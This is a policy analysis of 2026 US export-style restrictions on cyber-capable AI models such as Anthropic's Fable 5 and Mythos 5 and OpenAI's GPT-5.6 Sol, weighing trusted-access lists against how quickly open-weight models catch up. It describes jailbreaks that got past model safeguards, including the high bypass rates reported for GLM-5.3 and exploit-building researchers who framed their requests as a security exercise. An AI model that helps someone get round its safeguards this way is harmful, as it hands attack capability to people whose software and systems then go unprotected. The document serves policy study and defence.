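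The Congressional Research Service also warned that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if a major developer declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly or the review was too short. Section 3 of the order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing AI models. This limit applies only to section 3, so the Commerce Department could still use its powers under other laws.

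### From release to shutdown in three days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave members of Project Glasswing Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, the company needed a licence to export either model or to provide it to a foreign person anywhere. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the restriction also applied to some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

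Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night, including Americans.

| Dates | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | Glasswing members |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public | US organisations, with others to follow |

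Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, saying that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in the letter's "Annex A", to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the annex covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, so access to the more dangerous version was restored first, presumably because officials could check about a hundred named organisations but not the whole public.

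On 30 June the department lifted the requirement for both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

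Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 did not return to all its earlier users, although the law no longer required a licence. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to restore access for other Glasswing members at home and abroad, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Officials therefore kept some influence over the list without a legal requirement. Foreign members had the most reason to worry, because they had lost a defensive tool without warning and were not included in Annex A. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it showed that the European Union needed its own AI.

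### What the government and Anthropic said about the safeguards

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Commerce did not publish its reasons, and the fullest account of the government's case came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. The administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after the company refused.

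In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the night of the shutdown, Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. The company also said that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

On 30 June Anthropic disclosed a detail missing from its first statement. In one case, Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. When the company tested other models on the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risks beyond those of other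 public models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, so outsiders cannot check the company's account against a CAISI report.

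The two sides were partly applying different tests. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between a narrower test, under which a model is controlled because it adds to what an adversary can already do, and a broader one, under which having a sensitive ability is enough. Anthropic relied on the narrower test, which resembles the old "foreign availability" argument against export controls. Hoefer thinks the broader test deserves consideration because a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread. The broader test would also cover nearly every leading model, and it is easier to apply because officials need not know what every rival model can do.

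Anthropic has the stronger argument about the flaws in Amazon's report, because a Chinese model could already find them. Officials may have been more worried about what the next jailbreak would release, since only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a jailbreak that works broadly, but nobody had found one by the end of June, and Amazon's report was not evidence of one.

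None of this explains why the letter covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted users and with fewer safeguards to bypass. The reason may be that American officials thought some of those users were too close to China. Semafor reported that they had raised this concern, reportedly about a South Korean telecommunications company. According to Hoefer, a related report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos came from a single source. Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter.

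### Weights, answers and access

Commerce imposed the controls through an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. BIS had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the method was familiar but had never been used so broadly, because earlier letters concerned particular buyers and this one covered every foreigner.

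Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that a model with such hacking abilities could create that risk, but knows of no precedent for using the second ground to require a licence for every country.

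Whether the letter was lawful also depends on what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three possibilities.

Model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the servers Anthropic uses, and ordinary users never receive them, so a control on the weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, through the deemed-export rule. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

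US rules define controlled "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A model's instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify, and the user plainly receives them. But Lutnick restricted the models without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that answers the model has not yet written give at most potential access to technology, which BIS has said is not a release. BIS's rules on hacking tools also do not control exploits themselves, so the law might cover advice on developing an exploit but not the exploit.

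In practice, the letter stopped access to the service, which is the hardest part to call an export. Fable users never see the weights, design or code. BIS's 2014 advice on cloud software followed similar opinions in 2009 and 2011.

The government's best reply is that access starts to look like handing over the technology if it lets a foreign laboratory copy a model's abilities through distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though engineers can laboriously work out a program's source code from it.

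A blanket ban could also be a precaution. Rozenshtein suggests that if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block dangerous answers, the government might argue that it had to stop all foreign access to prevent them. The case would then depend on how good the safeguards were, which is in dispute.

Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that BIS does not yet have power over remote use. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to clarify a power that an agency may already have. Sanctions law might also let the government control remote use, as the Treasury already restricts some cloud services for Russia. But that law exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers might count as such.

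On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick to explain the decision. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as they understood the law to require before it controls an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). Unlike an ordinary licence application, an "is informed" letter does not need other departments' approval, so the government can ban a product worldwide with less internal review than it may give to a single sale.

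On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide, as happened in the *Progressive* and *Bernstein* cases. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could avoid a repeat by publishing a temporary entry on the control list that states which technical abilities concern it, so that every developer would know where the limit was.

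### About twenty customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, the day Lutnick issued Annex A, OpenAI announced that it was limiting access to its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. Only about 20 customers could use it at first, and OpenAI did not name them. The Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times that the administration had approved these customers. OpenAI, as quoted by Mayer Brown, said it had shared their participation with the government, which leaves unclear whether officials chose them, vetoed others or only received a list.

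OpenAI said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold. OpenAI accepted the restriction as a short-term step towards wider release within weeks, but objected to making such a government process the long-term default. It was less free to refuse than the word "request" suggests, because the government had just shut down a competitor's models.

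Just Security noted speculation that the government was using the June letter to single out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply-chain risk in February. Two weeks after the letter, officials also restricted Sol, a model from Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, which suggests that they were worried about hacking ability in general. However, they did not treat the two companies equally, because they asked OpenAI to hold Sol back before release but ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model that customers were already using.

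### The unpublished review framework

Executive Order 14409 gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary review. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline, but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Staff met AI companies the next day. Three people quoted in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) said that only companies taking part would receive the details.

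The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the administration nor the companies had to release the results of a review or disclose that one had happened. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had voluntarily disclosed that the company submitted its Astra model and found the process productive. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that by early November the administration had declined to give key documents to Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them under the freedom-of-information law.

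Smaller AI companies were among those who objected. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics feared Washington was quietly deciding who would get a head start in the AI race. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that the public would not learn the criteria, which companies were invited to take part, or which trusted partners could get early access. In 1998, by contrast, the public could read in the *Federal Register* that banks qualified for strong encryption and weapons makers did not.

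There is a case for some secrecy. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming. Officials would want to keep that knowledge private because it could help with both attack and defence. Publishing the classified tests might also show a foreign intelligence service which abilities the NSA considers dangerous, or help a developer build a model that scores just below the threshold.

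These reasons do not apply to the test for becoming a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on what an organisation does, so that a water company, for example, could tell whether it qualified. The paper also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which ones meet it. It recommends that federally funded research centres check the assessments, because they already work with secret material and do not depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

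### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term the administration now uses for AI. The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor would check those controls, and a committee of each company's board would oversee the work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

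The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The commitments concern how a company controls its own models, so they do not determine which customers may use a dangerous model.

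Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a turn away from the June order towards self-policing. But the administration did not repeal that order. On 4 October Trump also set up a group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

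### NSA vetting of unreleased models

VandeHei reported on 6 December that the NSA was examining unreleased models more closely than outsiders knew, and occasionally delaying their release, despite the government's light-touch public approach. He wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and likened the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He approves of it, and thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models for dangerous abilities.

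The report names neither its sources nor the models, so it is hard to tell how much is new. The "several" models could include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The report also does not explain what rejection means. Officials might have refused permission, or they might have expressed concern and left the company to decide, as a voluntary scheme would require.

The NSA's role was to be expected, because the June order put its director in charge of deciding which models are covered. It is less clear whether companies can refuse in practice. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next AI company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that ignores the NSA's advice therefore risks a letter like the one Anthropic received. The June order creates no rights that a company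 can enforce in court, so a developer that wanted to fight a delay would have to sue under another law. Suing would probably require it to disclose that officials considered its model dangerous.

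## Whether the precedents apply to AI models that find software flaws

Companies and officials restricted Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol using methods that others had tried on uranium, ciphers and viruses, such as lists of named organisations, export licences and identity checks. How well those methods worked depended largely on what the controller withheld and how many other people could make it.

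| Case | Withheld | Admitted | Head start | Leaks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Bomb designs, bomb material, enrichment equipment | Cleared staff, later approved countries | Four years over the Soviet Union | Fuchs's bomb design, Khan's centrifuge drawings | Britain repeated work already done |
| Cryptography research | Papers and methods of attack | Government specialists | About 4 to 16 years before 1990; unknown in 2026 | Merkle's paper | Some ciphers stayed weak |
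| Encryption exports | Strong encryption in American products | Americans, then foreign banks and similar buyers | None over determined buyers; some years for mass use | PGP | Lost sales, and weak modes still in use in 2015 |
| Hacking tools | Tools that make or control intrusion software | Most private buyers in friendly countries | None shown | Hacking Team's code and exploits | Legal doubt for honest researchers |
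| Pathogens | Listed microbes and toxins | Registered laboratories and approved people | None over teams able to build a virus | Anthrax spores, if the FBI was right about Ivins | Probably less research per dollar |
| Bird flu papers | Laboratory methods | Nobody, because the list never existed | None | Results presented in Malta | Half a year's delay |
| Advance notice of flaws | Details of unpatched flaws | Security companies and software distributors | Hours to two weeks, rarely months | Microsoft's data in 2012 | Smaller companies got no warning |
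| AI companies' programmes | Use of the strongest models for hacking | About 50 organisations, then 200, then wider tiers | About five months, by Anthropic's account | Reported unauthorised access | Many defenders waited |
| US control of AI access | Two Anthropic models and one from OpenAI | About 100 US organisations; about 20 OpenAI customers | None shown | None known | Customers lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks |

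In the precedents, the longest leads involved something hard to make, such as enriched uranium, or a problem that few outsiders were studying, such as differential cryptanalysis. Leads were short or absent when many capable people were working on the same thing, as they are now with flaw-finding AI, where several companies in at least two countries are training similar models. Most of the leaks in the precedents came from people with legitimate access, so strict vetting for a trusted list does not remove the risk of leaks.

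The table probably makes restriction look somewhat worse than it is. It would not include a secret that never came out or a purchase that someone abandoned because of a licence.

A trusted list for AI that finds software flaws can protect people only if four conditions all hold. The controller must have a chokepoint for restricting access, the head start must be long enough to use, the people admitted must be able to repair software in that time, and access must not leak beyond the list.

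### The chokepoint is the server

In 2022 Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which a developer lets people use an AI model through an interface it controls instead of giving them the model. The 2026 programmes work this way. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that the developer can monitor users and close accounts, and can also improve the safeguards when someone finds a way around them.

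Anthropic switched off two models worldwide in one evening. Few of those who controlled the older technologies had comparable power. Nobody could recall PGP from foreign computers or switch off the centrifuges that Khan's network had sold.

But a company controls only its own model, and the chokepoint disappears when someone else releases a model that can do the same work. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that it had found to be very good at discovering and exploiting flaws. It staged the release, holding back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

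*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the extra safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think open weights are dangerous. Stronger safeguards would have made little difference to a determined attacker. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, noted in its report on the earlier GLM-5.2 that anyone who runs an open-weight model privately can get around its safeguards, however robust.

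### How far open-weight models trail

Several groups have estimated how many months open-weight models are behind closed ones. AISI used 70 short security tasks and simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. Lyptus Research, a safety firm, used 291 tasks measured by how long they take human experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* gives a CAISI estimate that is not limited to hacking.

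| Source | Open-weight models | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Internal cyber tests | 6 to 10 |
| National Law Review, citing CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| The Decoder, citing Lyptus | Open models in general | Timed cyber tasks | 5.7 |
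| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 |

The 2026 estimates are fairly close, and AISI's suggest that the gap is shrinking. AISI considers the results from its simulated networks weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

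The precedents may apply to AI models that find software flaws, although for a while it looked as if they might not. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes July tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3. One test used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 wrote no exploits of the most serious kind, which let an attacker run any program on the victim's machine, while the strongest closed models wrote 20 on average. In a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the closed models reached step 28.5. However, Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and an attacker can try repeatedly.

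GLM-5.3 followed a month later. Fasano and colleagues say it can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. By that measure, the first Glasswing members had a head start of just under five months, slightly short of the six to twelve Anthropic had expected. Barry's estimate of a six- or seven-month lag is less alarming. Counted back from August, it puts GLM-5.3 level with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview came out, so GLM-5.3 was probably still weaker overall. Both findings can be right, because a model doesn't have to be the best overall to write the working exploit an attacker needs.

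The lead in finding flaws was smaller to begin with. The Israeli firm A Security planted 14 vulnerabilities in each of several purpose-built web applications and had seven models look for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, found 93% in every run, more than any of the closed models. It cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. But A Security sells this kind of scanning, used its own software to guide the models, and did not test Anthropic's models. Planted flaws in a web application are also probably easier to find than a bug that has been in an operating system for 27 years. Still, the result is consistent with Anthropic's admission that public models can find large numbers of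 flaws.

Closed models have kept improving too. On 1 December AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the US government had thought worth restricting in June, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a typical cost of $168 for the newer Astra model, but lists important caveats. The models' safeguards were off, no staff were watching the network, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, trusted users of the newest models have a capability that GLM-5.3's users apparently lack. Each large advance gives trusted users another head start of perhaps half a year to repair new flaws.

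Distillation may shorten these periods, but no good public measurement shows by how much. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at writing exploits. One plausible reason is that American companies block most requests for exploits, and a model trained on another model's answers cannot learn much from requests that were refused. If so, the safeguards on public models also protect trusted users' head start.

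### How much software gets repaired in time

A simple model shows why the speed of repair matters as much as the length of the lead. Suppose approved users know about a set of flaws from the first day, and repairs halve the number of unpatched flaws every *h* months. If rivals catch up after *L* months, the share fixed in time is

F = 1 − 2^(−L/h)

With a six-month lead and a halving time of three months, F = 1 − 2⁻², or 75%. That figure applies only to software that list members can get repaired. If that is 40% of the software people depend on, the share falls to 0.75 × 0.40, or 30%.

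These numbers are illustrations, and real repair rates vary widely. Qualys found 63% of critical flaws still open after a week. At a constant rate, the halving time would be ten or eleven days, and almost every machine would be safe within half a year. By contrast, Anthropic's dashboard in November showed patches for only 629 of the 5,087 open-source flaws the company had reported. If the average report had been waiting three months, which is a guess, the halving time would be about 16 months.

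| Halving time | Fixed with a 4-month lead | With 6 months | With 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 94% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 3 months | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 6 months | 37% | 50% | 69% |
| 16 months | 16% | 23% | 35% |

Even a short lead is enough for an organisation that repairs its own code in weeks. But if a volunteer project takes 16 months to fix half of its open flaws, extending the lead from four months to ten would still leave about two-thirds of them open. Funding its maintainers would help more than a stricter list.

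The assumption of a constant rate fails because people fix the easy machines first. Some hospital equipment and factory controllers may never get a patch, which is one reason attackers can still use flaws that are more than four years old. The model also assumes that approved users know every flaw at the start. If they find one halfway through a six-month lead, only three months remain to fix it, and the chance of a timely fix falls from 75% to 50%. Rivals also catch up gradually, matching approved users at finding simple flaws long before they match them at writing difficult exploits.

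The most serious problem is that a published fix can help attackers exploit the flaw before users have the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied this risk in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so its fixes appear in the source code before the update goes out. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version came out and asked it to work out the flaws from the newest fixes. The model then built a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

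This worked against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than two days, the fastest 12 hours, but setting up and testing the system had first cost more than $100,000. A similar sum spent on Chrome produced no working attack.

The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed another, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, so later attacks should be harder. But both browsers now release updates weekly, and a model that needs a day or two to build an attack can finish between updates. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to release them. Keeping source code closed may not be enough, since Mythos has worked out Windows fixes from the finished program.

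A long lead over rivals offers little protection against this kind of attack. If approved users report thousands of flaws, the resulting patches could make people who install updates late less safe for a time, even though most users are safer in the end.

### How many members a list can have

Admitting more members covers a larger share of software but also makes a leak more likely. The leak model for embargoes applies here too. If each of *n* members has an independent 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The 1% is invented. The last column gives the result for a six-month head start at the same rate.

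| Members | Comparable list | Leak within a year | Leak within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The two smallpox collections | 2% | 1% |
| 50 | Glasswing in April | 39% | 22% |
| 150 | The organisations Glasswing added in June | 78% | 53% |
| 200 | Glasswing after June | 87% | 63% |

Members' risks of a leak are not independent, because many members use the same cloud companies and login software, so one break-in could expose dozens of accounts. For the same average risk, these shared weaknesses make a year without leaks more likely than the table shows, but they make a bad year worse. Members also differ in size. If the 1% applied to each person instead of each organisation, an organisation with 75 users, the default limit for Anthropic's Red Team Access, would have a 53% chance of a leak.

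The damage from a leak depends more on what is leaked than on these percentages. The AI company can close a stolen account, although it may not notice the theft for some time. A stolen list of unpatched flaws becomes less useful as developers release fixes. The theft of model weights could not be undone, but that risk depends on the security of Anthropic and its cloud suppliers, not on how many customers they have.

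A company can therefore admit many more people to a hosted service than a government could safely trust with a blueprint. This weakens the case for a very short list, unless the members also see one another's findings.

### Controls after the weights are public

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates are the chips that train and run the models, the cloud companies that rent out those chips, and the unpublished weights of the next model.

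Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to enriched uranium, because they are scarce and few firms can make them. Withholding them can slow the training of the next model, but it does little about a model that already exists, since $1,000 worth of computing was enough to attack Firefox. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of what CoCom's record means for controls on China, questions whether export controls are as powerful as their supporters believe. Just Security accepts that controls on chipmaking equipment still cause costs and delays, but doubts that they can decide who leads in AI.

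Cloud companies could monitor their customers for attacks. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* favours focusing on cloud services, identity systems and monitoring rather than on chips. Monitoring could catch some attackers, because many would rather rent a large model than buy the machines to run it. But it did not catch the Firefox researchers, who met no refusals from any provider, including Z.ai. They had told the model that it was doing a security exercise, and an attacker could tell it the same thing.

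The Chinese government could do more than any American agency to limit access to the weights of future models, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open ones. On 16 October it proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that 23 of them concern AI. The thresholds for models include 10²⁶ training calculations, two trillion weights and a place in the world's top ten on relevant rankings. Foreigners could still use the models through websites and apps, whereas the US government restricted access to a hosted service in June.

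The consultation ended on 15 November. Companies already have to register some transfers, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that it is less clear what counts as exporting an AI model than what counts as exporting metal. If the final rules cover publishing weights online, the next model like GLM-5.3 might reach foreigners only as a hosted service. American trusted users would then keep their lead for longer, but that would depend on a decision that officials in Beijing could reverse. Anyone with a copy of GLM-5.3 could still use it.

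### The case for trusted lists

The strongest reason to expect restrictions on AI models to work better than the older controls is that software repairs keep their value after others get the technology. American secrecy about the plutonium bomb design lost its purpose once the Soviet Union had the design, but the 271 flaws that Mozilla had fixed in Firefox 150 stayed fixed after Z.ai released GLM-5.3. A short lead can therefore be valuable if defenders use it to fix flaws. Encryption controls had no comparable benefit, because delaying a foreign buyer by a year did not make anyone permanently safer.

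In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made a similar case for "differential access". Developers would give defenders earlier or fuller access than everyone else, and restrict more dangerous tools more tightly. Widely available tools could still favour defence if developers helped defenders adopt them. The proposal suits the present situation better than a single list, because scanning code is much less dangerous than attacking a live network. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tiers now roughly follow this pattern.

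Hosting also lets a company correct its mistakes. It can close a dishonest member's account, or relax a safeguard within days if the safeguard blocks too much honest work.

### The objections

Critics of the restrictions point to the poor record of controls on knowledge and software. In June a writer in Lawfare argued that free models had already become extremely useful for organising attacks, citing a test of Kimi 2.5, which was released in January. The model was competitive on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws, the ability that led to the restrictions on Mythos. The argument was therefore premature in June, but it became much stronger in August. The historical comparison is also a little unfair, because the encryption rules had to work indefinitely, while a head start has to last only until the flaws are repaired. Supporters of trusted lists can use that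 reply only if the repairs get done, and most repairs to open-source software had not been done by November.

Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises a different objection, that tighter access will strengthen a handful of companies and agencies, and that officials could use safety controls to punish a company they dislike. It also says that restricting access diverts attention from patching and stronger defences. While the government was restricting models, it was proposing to cut $700 million from the budget of its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

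Funding CISA does not rule out limiting Mythos. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups when it launched its trusted list, and the June order told officials to help small hospitals and utilities. The essay concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind. Its objection to permanent controls is harder to answer. Publishing admission criteria and a fixed end date would address much of it, but the government has published neither.

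Many security specialists want a longer list. Two days after the June shutdown, 54 of them signed an open letter calling for it to end. They warned that taking the best tools from defenders without good reason was dangerous while adversaries were advancing quickly (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*). Some signatories work for companies that sell security products, but they also know what defenders use. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* goes further, arguing that as many defenders as possible should have the tools, "even if malicious actors also gain access along the way".

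The usual reply is that attackers can use a new tool at once, while defenders need weeks or months to repair the flaws it finds. That was a good reason to start with a short list in April, when no public model could write exploits nearly as well. It is a weaker reason to keep defenders waiting for the same abilities now that criminals can download GLM-5.3. Open weights also help defenders. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, the company defended itself partly with open-weight models, The Decoder reports. The reply still applies to newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which has abilities that no open-weight model has yet matched in public tests.

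Restrictions can also drive foreign users away. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that the United States would hurt its own AI companies if it could switch off their models overnight. According to National Law Review, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed in mid-2026 by OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many different models. Most of the growth in that share came before the shutdown and was probably due more to price than to fear of restrictions. An article in Lawfare also argues that the United States cannot stay ahead by keeping its best models for itself.

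A bank in Paris that switches to a downloaded Chinese model leaves the monitored system. Anthropic can no longer see misuse on that bank's account or offer it early access to the next model's findings, and the bank still has the same software to repair. An American official who thinks it is worth losing some foreign customers to keep a dangerous tool away from hostile governments would also have to weigh these effects.
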